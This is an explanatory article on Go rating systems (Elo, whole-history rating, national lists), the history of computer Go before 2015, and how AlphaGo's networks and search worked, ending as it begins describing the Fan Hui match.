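# AlphaGo from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol, and how to tell a strong Go player from the best one

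## How the strength of Go players is measured

DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the most successful players in the history of the game, by four games to one. How much each win proved depends on how strong the loser was. Go has several ways of measuring a player's strength, and they sometimes disagree, mostly because they measure different things.

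### The game, the handicap and the clock

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and most of its players still live in East Asia. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can remove an enemy stone or connected group of stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

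Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi, in the final score. Komi includes a half point, which rules out a tie. It began at 4.5 points and has gradually risen. According to *Analysis of Korean Baduk rating system and dum* (Cho and Jang, 2019), whose title uses the Korean words for Go and komi, Korea and Japan now use 6.5 points, and China and Taiwan use 7.5. AlphaGo's matches used 7.5.

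A game with normal komi and no other adjustment is an even game. When the players differ greatly in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move. Perhaps half of all Go games start this way. Handicap stones also give Go players a unit of strength that chess players lack, so they can describe one player as "two stones stronger" than another.

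Professional games also vary in length, from five minutes to six hours per player according to Cho and Jang, who note that mistakes often decide the fastest games. When the main time runs out, most events switch to byoyomi, which is overtime in short periods. Under the *Tournament conditions* of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's largest Go association, each player gets 60 minutes and then three periods of 30 seconds. A player who moves within 30 seconds keeps the period for the next move, but one who takes longer loses it. A player who loses all three periods loses the game.

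### What a dan rank records

Amateurs start at about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time.

National associations rank professionals on a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan (1p to 9p). The steps are much smaller, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, and the whole scale covers two or three stones. Professionals are promoted for winning enough games or doing well in particular tournaments, sometimes skip several ranks after one result, and are never demoted. More than a hundred people hold 9 dan, and many of them no longer compete.

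A player's rank can lag behind their strength as well as outlast it. Lee Changho of South Korea was a 7 dan in 1994 and won 13 titles in 1995, by a count that the Go historian John Fairbairn posted in a forum discussion with Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist who rates professional players. Lee Changho was not promoted to 9 dan until 1996, yet Coulom's retrospective list for 1 January of that year has him first in the world by a wide margin. Fan Hui's 2 dan and Lee Sedol's 9 dan show that Lee Sedol had achieved more, but nobody can work out the odds of a game from their ranks.

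### The Elo formula

For odds one needs a rating. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born American physicist, devised the standard system for chess. Each player has a number R, and the formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 230 points above B, the exponent is −230/400 = −0.575. Since 10^−0.575 is about 0.266, A's chance of winning is 1/1.266, or 79%. With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and A's chance is 1/1.1, or 91%. The prediction depends only on the gap and would not change if everyone gained a thousand points, so a rating of 3600 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings on the same list.

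After each game, ordinary Elo changes a player's rating by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the probability above, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 20, the 79% favorite gains about 4 points by winning and loses about 16 by losing. The system then discards the game and keeps only the new rating.

### Whole-history rating

A rating system loses information when it discards past games. *Whole-History Rating* (Coulom, 2008) gives the example of two newcomers, A and B, who play many games, but only against each other. Their ratings become accurate relative to each other, but not relative to everyone else. If A then does well against established players, A's rating rises. B's rating should rise too, because the earlier games show how strong B is relative to A, but ordinary Elo leaves it unchanged.

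Coulom keeps the Elo win formula but gives each player a separate rating for every day on which they played, instead of a single number. The method assumes that strength drifts at random between those days, with small changes much more likely than large ones, and that the variance of the drift grows in proportion to the time elapsed. In Coulom's tests, a variance of 14 Elo² per day gave the best predictions. This corresponds to a typical drift (one standard deviation) of about 20 points over a month and a little over 70 over a year.

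For any set of rating curves, one per player, the method multiplies the probability of the recorded results given those curves by the probability that ratings would drift that way in the first place. It then searches for the set of curves that makes this product largest. This is ordinary Bayesian inference using every player's games at once, so A's wins over established opponents also raise B's rating. A couple of imaginary games against an average player keep an unbeaten newcomer's rating from becoming infinite.

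A new result changes the estimate of a player's past strength as well as their present strength, because someone who loses three games this week was probably a little weaker last month than their rating suggested at the time. Coulom's graph for the Go program Crazy Stone shows the rating climbing through a stretch in which the program played no games. The program did better after the gap than before it, so it most likely improved in between, though a member of the forum thread *Whole History Rating* at first suspected a fault in the graph.

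Coulom's website revises past ratings as new results come in, which makes it hard to establish who was number one on a given day. In August 2019 the Korean professional Shin Jinseo lost three games in a week, and the site cut his rating from 3703 to 3688. It then listed his career peak as 3689, according to a forum member who had been recording the numbers (*Shin Jinseo*, 2019). A rating printed in a newspaper at the time can therefore differ from the one on the site today, even if both were calculated correctly by the same method.

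Coulom compared whole-history rating with ordinary Elo on 2.3 million even games from KGS, an online Go server. Whole-history rating picked the winner in 55.8% of them and Elo in 55.1%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, partly because the server pairs players of similar strength, which makes the winner hard to predict by any method. Most of the players were also amateurs, so the test supports the method in general but gives little evidence of how well it separates the third-best professional from the eighth.

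### What the ranking lists count

In July 2015 Coulom, who posts on the Go forum Life in 19x19 as Rémi (2015), opened goratings.org. Most people cite this unofficial world ranking when they say who was number one. It applies whole-history rating to the games in go4go.net, a commercial database of professional game records. It uses the results but not the moves, and a game in a world final counts the same as any other.

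Rating gaps between players can be read as Elo gaps. That August the site rated Iyama Yuta, the leading player in Japan, 104 points above Yamashita Keigo, which implies a 64.5% chance of beating him. Forum members checked the record and found that Iyama had won 61% of his games against Yamashita overall and 69% since 2012.

The games missing from the site matter more. The database's owner said that it covered nearly all major tournaments from the main stage onward but had few games from the preliminaries. So top players' records are nearly complete, while many of their opponents' are not. Older records are even less complete. For 1990, the database had 11 games by Lee Changho, six wins and five losses. Fairbairn counted 78 wins and 12 losses for him that year. Coulom supposed that the missing games were against weaker players.

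Sparse data can also produce odd rankings near the top. One professional ranked 16th at the launch based on only three games, and Coulom promised to order players by the lower end of a confidence interval instead. Iyama ranked 14th at the launch and eighth four days later, after the newest games were added. A private Japanese list for the same month had Iyama 24th.

Part of the reason is that Japanese professionals mostly play one another. Dave Sigaty, another forum member, collected the 3,150 games behind ten months of the official Chinese ratings. Of these, 460 were against Koreans and only 62 against Japanese players. A rating system can rank Iyama precisely among Japanese professionals, but it has very few games for comparing them with everyone else.

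The national associations measure strength differently. Until 2009 the Korean association awarded bonus points for titles. Cho and Jang criticize this system because the size of each bonus was arbitrary, the yearly total changed with the number of tournaments, and the points arrived on average six months after the good play that earned them. Since 2009 the association has used a variant of Elo by the statistician Bae Taeil and published a top 100 every month. Bae's formula has 800 where Elo's has 400, so a 230-point gap on the Korean list means a 66% chance of winning, not 79%. K is 14, multiplied by a weight that ranges from 1.0 for a minor preliminary to 3.0 for the last stage of a top-class event. A win against an equally rated opponent therefore adds 7 points at the lowest weight and 21 at the highest.

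Those weights bring back a little of the old title system. The association sorts tournaments into classes by total prize money. A poster in the thread *World ranking by Dr Bae Taeil* pointed out that Japan's purses are the largest, which would favor Japanese title winners when Bae applies the formula to the whole world. Iyama was fifth on the list discussed there, and another poster remembered him in the thirties on the previous list.

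Cho and Jang checked the Korean ranking against a simpler model that gives every game from 2012 to 2015 equal weight, and found broadly the same order, with some exceptions. Because the simpler model ignores when games were played, it can overrate players whose results are declining. Kim Seungjae, for example, ranked seventh in the simpler model but 27th on the official list. Kim's results had worsened each year, from 52 wins and 18 losses in 2012 to 25 wins and 21 losses in 2015.

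China's official ratings are also based on results, but they cover more games than go4go's because they include many whose moves nobody published. In Japan, a player's standing depends mostly on holding the Honinbo or another major domestic title, and also on dan rank. A private enthusiast compiled the numerical list that forum members consulted in 2015.

### Four meanings of "best"

Lists differ because people disagree about what "the best player in the world" means. It can mean the player with the highest current rating, the most major titles, the best chance of winning one particular match, or the greatest career. The example below compares four invented professionals, and the match is against a fifth, a challenger rated 3620.

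| Player | Current rating | Major international titles | Record against the challenger | Years as number one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han | 3640 | 1 | 2–6 | 1 |
| Mori | 3560 | 11 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Seo | 3600 | 4 | 8–2 | 0 |
| Qiu | 3380 | 8 | 0–3 | 13 |

Han has the highest rating and Mori the most titles. Qiu dominated for 13 years, when there were fewer international titles to win, and most historians would call that the greatest career. Seo is probably the best choice to play the challenger. The rating formula gives Han a 53% chance of beating Seo, but Seo has won eight of their ten games. Ten games is a small sample, and if the two were evenly matched, Seo would still win at least eight about one time in eighteen. A careful selector would therefore lean toward Seo without being sure.

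In 2014 Lee Sedol and the Chinese professional Gu Li played a ten-game match that fans said would settle who was the best player of their time. A critic in the thread *World ranking as of end of September by Dr Bae Yaeil* objected, correctly, that the two stood only fifth and fourteenth on the rating list. Someone replied, also correctly, that they had won 14 and 7 major international titles, far more than anyone ranked above them.

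Shin Jinseo is an example of the other kind. By the summer of 2019 Shin had the highest rating that forum members had seen for anyone, but no international title. In the thread *Shin Jinseo*, one member counted Shin's results since 2016 as one win and six losses against Ke Jie, the top-rated Chinese player, and four wins and seven losses against the Korean Park Junghwan. Some of those losses date from when Shin was about 16 and weaker, which a raw head-to-head record doesn't show. In February 2020 Shin won the LG Cup, a major international title, beating Ke Jie in an earlier round and Park in the final.

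Careers are the hardest to compare, because ratings from different eras have no common reference point. At the end of 2016 Ke Jie had a rating of 3634 on Coulom's site, while Lee Changho's lifetime best was 3559. Members in the thread *The Reign of Ke Jie* (2016) noted that the pool of rated players had grown much larger since Lee Changho's prime, which stretches the scale at both ends, and that a champion whose opponents are all 100 or 200 points weaker gains few points by beating them. Coulom agreed that comparing today's ratings with past ones is "not very meaningful" unless some player of fixed strength, such as a machine, anchors the scale. Lee Changho's lead over contemporaries is a safer measure. At the start of 1996 Lee Changho was 156 points ahead of the second-best player in the world, which implies a 71% chance of winning a game between them.

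### Why stones and points convert only roughly

Estimates of how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth vary widely, though people who write about AlphaGo often convert between the two. DeepMind's paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), equates one amateur dan on KGS with a gap of about 230 points. When the East German Go commission adopted Elo ratings in 1989, it found that 100 points a rank fitted the existing stone ranks better than the 200 used in chess, according to Franco Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*. His companion article, *The Go Ranking System of Robert Ryder*, argues that any fixed rate must be a compromise because the two scales are not linearly related.

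Each rank spans 100 points on the European Go Federation (EGF) scale. Under the federation's official formula, however, the same gap in points gives the higher-rated player a better chance of winning as both players get stronger. The table below shows examples calculated with the formula. Its last column shows the gap on the ordinary Elo scale that gives the same chance of winning.

| EGF ratings | Approximate level | Stronger player wins | Ordinary Elo gap |
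|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 v 1000 | 10 kyu v 11 kyu | 58% | 54 |
| 2100 v 2000 | 1 dan v 1 kyu | 64% | 97 |
| 2700 v 2600 | 7 dan v 6 dan, amateur | 75% | 187 |
| 2940 v 2840 | 9 dan professional v one full rank lower | 85% | 298 |

If one rank is one stone all the way up, a stone is worth about 50 Elo points among weak players and about 300 among the strongest. This is probably because strong players waste less, so a professional can win with an advantage that a beginner would throw away three times in one game. A large Elo gap between strong players can therefore be quite small in stones. In the thread *Iyama's world ranking*, one member guessed that Ke Jie was almost a stone stronger than Iyama. Another replied that Ke Jie would struggle to give even two stones to the best Chinese trainees, who would rank around 300th in the world on turning professional. That is a player's opinion and not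 a measurement, but it fits the table.

Unlike ratings, handicap stones help compare players when one wins nearly every even game. A few hundred even games can't reliably distinguish a 99.8% win rate from a 99.99% one. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, so Silver and colleagues gave those programs a four-stone handicap. With this handicap, AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone.

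### When one number is not enough

Every rating system described here assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A is the favorite against B, and B against C, then A is the favorite against C. Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. No three ratings can fit these results, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each pair plays the same number of games, the best a rating system can do is rate all three players the same and predict 50% for each pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points.

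In the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, Bill Spight, who once ran a rating system, suggested thinking of a player as having several different strengths, with the rating as an average that depends on which opponents the player has faced. A player who is bad at keeping surrounded groups alive will have a lower rating among opponents who are good at killing such groups. A rating therefore applies to games against a new opponent only if the player has already faced a wide variety of others.

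The thread was about a case where that condition failed badly. Leela Zero is an open-source Go program that improves by playing against itself, and its developers rated each new version by its score against the one before. They also occasionally tested it against an unchanging copy of ELF, a rival program. On Leela Zero's scale, that copy's rating rose 882 points, from 11,198 in early May 2018 to 12,080 at the end of July. By the formula, a player with an 882-point lead should win 99.4% of games, but here both ratings belonged to the same program.

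Over the same period Leela Zero had gained 1,114 points on its own scale, but one member calculated that only about 230 of them were real improvement against ELF. Luck explained part of the excess. A new version replaced the old one if it won at least 55% of 400 test games. An equally strong version had about a 1 in 39 chance of passing, and each time one did, the scale rose by some 36 points without any real improvement. Spight thought the rest arose because successive versions shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit but that games among themselves would not expose.

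## Computer Go before AlphaGo, and how the 2015 program worked

For most of the history of computer Go, a professional was sure to beat any program in an even game, so people measured the gap in handicap stones. In 1998 a strong player could give the best programs 25 to 30 stones and still win. By 2012 a program had beaten a 9 dan professional with a handicap of only four stones. The handicap didn't fall any further for the next three years, which probably accounts for some of the pessimism that AlphaGo overturned.

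### From 29 stones to four

Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program, in 1968, and it could just about beat a beginner, according to a history by Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). Thirty years later the best programs were still very weak. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and amateur 6 dan, gave a 29-stone handicap to The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs in the world, and won by six points. In the University of Alberta's *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller called most of the program's moves reasonable. Its main fault was that it kept fighting a stronger opponent on equal terms, when slow, safe moves would have preserved much of its lead.

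The Ing Foundation of Taiwan tied prize money to the same scale. The winner of its yearly computer tournament could play three trainee professionals, who were about amateur 6 dan, for a prize that grew as the handicap shrank, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than a million US dollars) for winning without a handicap. Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the prizes for 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and for 11 stones in 1997. No program ever won the nine-stone prize, and the contest ended around 2000.

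In 1997 a program given 11 stones beat trainee professionals, but a year later another program lost to an amateur despite being given 29. The likely reason, according to Nick Wedd, who kept a list of games between people and programs at computer-go.info, is that the old programs repeated their mistakes, and people who played them often learned to exploit this. The young players who lost to HandTalk in 1995 had met it only once before. Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player at amateur 5 kyu, spent many games looking for its weaknesses, and by 1998 he could give the commercial version at least 17 stones and win. Wedd thought a persistent opponent could gain nine stones or more this way.

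### Monte Carlo tree search

The programs of the 1990s were weak because the method that worked for chess did not work for Go. A chess program looks ahead through its possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, then scores the positions it reaches, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Looking ahead is much harder in Go. The number of possible games is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of the game. Silver and colleagues use b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, which gives about 10^124 games, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, which gives about 10^360.

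Scoring a position is a worse problem. All Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear until much later in the game.

In 2006 Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published versions of a method that avoids scoring altogether. Monte Carlo tree search judges a position by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends, doing this many times, and counting the wins. Jonathan Schaeffer, Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto described the cycle in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*:

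1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a path through the moves it has already examined until it reaches the edge of that tree.
2. From there it plays random moves for both sides to the end of the game.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every move on the path.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

Moves that do well receive more of the later simulations, so the tree grows deepest where play looks most promising. At the end, the program plays the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher win rate. Winning 7 simulations out of 10 might be luck, but winning 65,000 out of 100,000 almost certainly isn't.

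These programs grew steadily stronger on faster computers, which had done little for the older ones. On 7 August 2008 MoGo, a French program running on 800 processors of a European supercomputer, played Kim Myungwan, an 8 dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap and won by 1.5 points. Kim told the American Go E-Journal (2008) that MoGo was "two or maybe three dan", meaning amateur dan. Kim had also won two very fast games giving nine and eleven stones, and lost one giving twelve. Six weeks later Kim gave MoGo seven stones and won twice. In one of those games the program spent moves 39 to 73 chasing stones it could not capture.

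David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the August match, suspected that the next nine stones would "fall quickly". The next five had done so by 17 March 2012, when Zen, a Japanese program by Ojima Yoji running on four linked PCs, beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four (American Go E-Journal, *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones*, 2012). Takemiya said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far."

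The table gives some of the games listed at computer-go.info. Exact scores for 2013 and 2014 come from records at CWI, a Dutch research institute.

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan 8p | 9 | Program won by 1.5 |
| Sep 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori 4p | 8 | Program won |
| Feb 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun 9p | 7 | Chou won three of four |
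| Mar 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki 9p | 5, then 4 | Program won both |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio 9p | 4 | Program won by 2.5 |
| Mar 2013 | Zen | Ishida Yoshio 9p | 4 | Ishida won |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto 9p | 4 | Program won by 2.5 |
| Mar 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto 9p | 4 | Yoda won |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun 9p | 3 | Cho won |
| Nov 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao 7p | 4, 5, then 6 | Lian won the first two |

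These are single exhibition games, and Diamond doubted how seriously the professionals took them. Still, in November 2015 one of the better publicly known programs needed six stones to beat a strong Chinese professional, a month after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui without a handicap in a match that was still secret.

### Even games against a strong amateur

The German IT company codecentric sponsored a yearly contest between a Go program and an amateur. According to its *Man vs. Machine* (2014), only a very strong amateur could hope to beat a professional with a four-stone handicap, and the contest tested programs at about that level. The human player in 2014 and 2015 was Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had won the German championship eleven times. Dickhut told codecentric (2014) that he had taken little interest in Go programs until two or three years earlier because they were too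 weak.

Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, both in even games. Each program won the first game by 1.5 points and then lost the next three. Coulom, posting as Rémi in *How many chess programmers are turning to Go?*, wrote that he had not expected Crazy Stone to win even one game, since it was running on a six-core desktop computer. Two matches are too few to prove that Dickhut was learning the programs' habits, but Wedd had noticed a similar pattern in a series of games between MoGo and Taiwanese players in 2009. Whenever both sides won at least one game, the human lost the first and won the rest.

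Before Zen's 2015 match against Dickhut, Kato Hideki of the Zen team put the program's chances at 25% or less, because Dickhut was at least 200 Elo points stronger (interview in codecentric, 2015). A 200-point gap gives the weaker player a 24% chance of winning a single game, but only about a 9% chance of winning three games out of five. The match began on 3 October 2015, according to Weiqi To Go's *Go Commentary* (2015). Two days later, AlphaGo played its first game against Fan Hui.

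### Who said it would take a decade

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had previously believed a win over a professional in an even game to be "at least a decade away". They cite three works for this. Two are surveys, by Schaeffer (2000) and Müller (2002). Both came out before Monte Carlo tree search, and ten years from either had passed by 2012. The third is a 2014 magazine article, the only one of the three that can show what people thought shortly before the match. In *AlphaGo*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Silver and Hassabis (2016) credit the forecast to unnamed "experts" and give it as ten years until a program could beat one of the world's *elite* professionals, which is harder than beating any professional at all.

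At the end of the 2014 IEEE Spectrum article, Schaeffer found it plausible that a program would soon beat Go's grand masters, and added that ten years earlier he had not expected this in his lifetime. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who built the chess computer Deep Blue, already believed in *Cracking Go* (2007) that a Go machine could reach world-champion strength, although the best programs still lost to good amateurs at the time.

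Kato agreed with the skeptics that Go programs still lacked something major. Kato thought the most important step was to combine Monte Carlo search with a program that could work out which groups live and which die, which nobody had managed in half a century. AlphaGo did not include such a program.

The handicap record supported either view. Programs went from needing nine handicap stones to needing four in about three and a half years. At that pace, they would have reached even games with professionals in early 2015. But anyone who looked only at the years after 2012 would have seen no progress and had no basis for predicting when that would happen.

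### AlphaGo's policy network

The version that played in October 2015, now called AlphaGo Fan, still used Monte Carlo tree search but added neural networks to guide the search. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. AlphaGo's policy network suggests which moves are worth examining, and its value network estimates who is winning.

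DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate people. The data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Those ranks are on the amateur scale, so AlphaGo's human examples probably came mostly from strong amateurs. The network receives a position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 points. The grids mark things like the color of each stone, how long ago a player placed it, how many empty points its group touches and whether a basic capturing sequence would work. Thirteen layers then turn these grids into a probability for every legal move. After each example, training moves the weights σ in the direction that makes the human's move a more likely under the network's probabilities p for the position s:

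Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips that run neural networks quickly. On a million positions held back from training, the best network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time. The best published result from other groups was 44.4%.

AlphaGo played Fan Hui with a smaller network that predicted 55.4% of moves, not the one that predicted 57.0%. When the two networks played each other without search, the more accurate one won 69% of games. But it took 55 milliseconds to evaluate a position, against 5 for the smaller one, because it averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board. This left AlphaGo's search less time for other positions, and with search, the version using the more accurate network won only 5% of games.

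DeepMind traded away even more accuracy for speed in a second, very simple policy used to play games out to the end. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but chose each move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the full network.

### Improvement by self-play

A network trained to predict strong amateurs' moves learns their mistakes too, so DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and trained it to win by playing against earlier versions of itself. It played about 1.3 million games in one day on 50 GPUs. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. The update rule is the one above multiplied by the game's result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

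DeepMind picked the opponent at random from a pool of past versions, so that the network would not learn only to beat its latest self. (Leela Zero's inflated ratings show what can go wrong when a program tests itself mainly against its own last version.)

The improved network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan on KGS that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

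### The value network

The value network takes a position and outputs a number between −1 and +1, the expected result if the self-play network played both sides from there. DeepMind trained it to minimize the squared difference between this number and the game's actual result.

The first attempt to train the value network used positions from complete human games, and it failed. A game of 200 moves supplies 200 positions, each differing from the next by one stone and all sharing the same final result, so the network can do well in training by memorizing which game it is looking at. Its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

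DeepMind therefore had the program play over 30 million games against itself and kept one position from each. In each game, the imitating network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one completely random legal move to add variety, and the stronger self-play network finished the game. The position just after the random move became the training example. This used a whole game for each example, but the network judged new positions almost as well as those it had trained on, with errors of 0.234 and 0.226 respectively.

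One evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playing the position out many times with the strong policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search combines them

For each move it is considering in a position, AlphaGo stores three numbers. P is the probability the policy network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q is the average result of those simulations. Each simulation follows the move with the highest Q + u, where u is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has not yet explored much:

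u = 5 × P × √(visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + N)

Suppose a position has had 100 simulations. Move A has P = 0.5, N = 80 and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.1, N = 20 and Q = 0.20. A's bonus is 0.31 and B's is 0.24, so their totals are 0.41 and 0.44. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the policy network gave A five times the probability. If B's average stays the same, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after three simulations of B the search goes back to A.

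When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the fast policy plays the game out once to a result z, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ set to 0.5. If the network's estimate is +0.3 and the rollout ends in a loss (z = −1), V is −0.35. A single rollout is very noisy, but Q averages over many. AlphaGo then updates Q and N for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.

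The search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one. The self-play policy was better for training the value network.

DeepMind measured how much each part contributed by removing the parts in turn and rating the resulting programs, all on one machine. For comparison, Crazy Stone was rated 1929.

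| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes (no search) | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Much of AlphaGo's gain came from adding a good policy network to a kind of search that already existed. Its value network could judge any Go position, which Silver and Hassabis describe as a problem people had thought impossible. Removing that network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 Elo points, less than removing the rollouts (713) or the policy network (813). Without it, AlphaGo would still have been the strongest program in the world by a wide margin.

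### The internal tournament

DeepMind then played AlphaGo against the strongest other programs, with about five seconds per move. Each program ran on the best hardware it supported, so the hardware was not equal.

| Program | Hardware | Rank on KGS | Elo | Elo with four stones | AlphaGo's wins giving four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | – | 3140 | – | – |
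| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | – | 2890 | – | – |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 6 dan | 1929 | 2526 | 77% |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 6 dan | 1888 | 2413 | 86% |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 2 dan | 1298 | 1756 | 99% |
| Fuego | 16 CPUs | – | 1148 | – | – |
| GNU Go | 1 CPU | 5 kyu | 431 | – | – |

The single-machine version's only loss in 495 even games seems to have been to Zen. The four-stone handicap was slightly smaller than normal because White kept its 7.5 points of komi, which AlphaGo's value network needed. This made the handicap worth three free moves instead of the usual three and a half. The four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, which fits the earlier observation that a stone is worth more Elo to stronger players.

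Extra GPUs helped AlphaGo most when it had few. In a separate test with two seconds per move, AlphaGo on one machine had a rating of 2181 with one GPU, 2738 with two, 2850 with four and 2890 with eight. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, and from 48 CPUs to 1,202, added 250 points, and increasing to 280 GPUs added only 28 more. By DeepMind's own conversion, those 250 points made the many-machine version, which played Fan Hui, roughly one amateur dan stronger than the single-machine one. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was about 250 points above Crazy Stone, so its lead was not due only to a bigger computer.

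### Why these games say nothing about professionals

All the tournament games were between programs. The ratings look like human ones only because DeepMind fixed the scale using Fan Hui's rating and added the ten games AlphaGo played against him. Without those, AlphaGo's rating of 2890 would mean only that it was 961 points above Crazy Stone.

AlphaGo's results against Crazy Stone don't establish that it was already stronger than the 9 dan professionals Ishida and Yoda. Crazy Stone had beaten both with a four-stone handicap, and AlphaGo usually won when it gave Crazy Stone four stones. But the professionals lost only one game each, by 2.5 points, with half an hour and then 30 seconds a move. AlphaGo's games used five seconds a move, a slightly smaller effective handicap and a later version of Crazy Stone. Any of these differences could be worth a stone.

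The argument also depends on strength being a single quantity, which DeepMind's own results show isn't quite true. By the ratings in the first table, AlphaGo without its value network should have beaten AlphaGo without rollouts in 80% of their games, but it won only 61%. Against Crazy Stone, the version without the value network won 98% of its games and the version without rollouts won 74%. Crazy Stone also relies on rollouts, so it may have had weaknesses that some versions of AlphaGo exploited better than others and that a professional might not share. A writer for Scientific American noted that a human expert was a much greater challenge than other programs, because professionals were still much better. If AlphaGo had a flaw that no program could exploit, 495 games against programs would not have revealed it.

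## The match with Fan Hui, October 2015

To find out how AlphaGo would do against a professional, DeepMind invited Fan Hui to London. Fan was born in Xi'an in 1981 and turned professional in China in 1996. He moved to France four years later, and became a French citizen and coach of the national team. He won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. He held the low professional rank of 2 dan and stood about 600th in the world.

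### What a European title was worth

Nearly all the top professionals lived in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so a European title showed only that a player could beat others in Europe. Go Ratings, Coulom's site, lists 14 games that Fan played between December 2013 and August 2015. He lost all nine against players rated 3189 or higher, who came from those four places, and won all five against players rated 2912 or lower. His last three wins, including one against the French amateur 6 dan Thomas Debarre, came on consecutive days in the summer of 2015, when he took his third European title.

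A member of the forum thread *Fan Hui*, which longshanks opened in 2016, estimated that Fan lost one in every five to ten games against the other top Europeans, and otherwise lost only to visitors from Asia. That would put him 240 to 380 Elo points above the other Europeans. Go Ratings has him only 101 points above Ali Jabarin, his opponent in the last of those three games, which implies a 64% chance of winning. The site has few games between Europeans and anyone else, and it once ranked Debarre above Rin Kaiho, a Japanese 9 dan with many titles. The forum member found this absurd, even though Rin was old by then.

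Fan had almost no chance against the best players in the world. When he lost to Park Junghwan in December 2013, Park was 641 points ahead by the site's current figures. At that gap, Fan would expect to win about one game in 41. The gap is about two handicap stones if a stone is worth around 300 points among strong players, as the European formula suggests.

Fan's own rating was uncertain. He had played nine games against professionals based in Asia and won none, and it is hard to judge a player's strength from heavy defeats by much stronger opponents. By the formula, a player with his rating would lose all nine games about 30% of the time, and a player 200 points weaker would lose them all about 67% of the time. Another member of the thread, hyperpape, would not trust a rating on the site until a player had at least a dozen games against Asian professionals, including either a few wins or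 many losses to the lower-ranked ones.

### Playing conditions

The match ran from 5 to 9 October 2015, in private with just a few spectators, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. DeepMind kept it secret until 27 January 2016, when it announced the result along with the paper in Nature.

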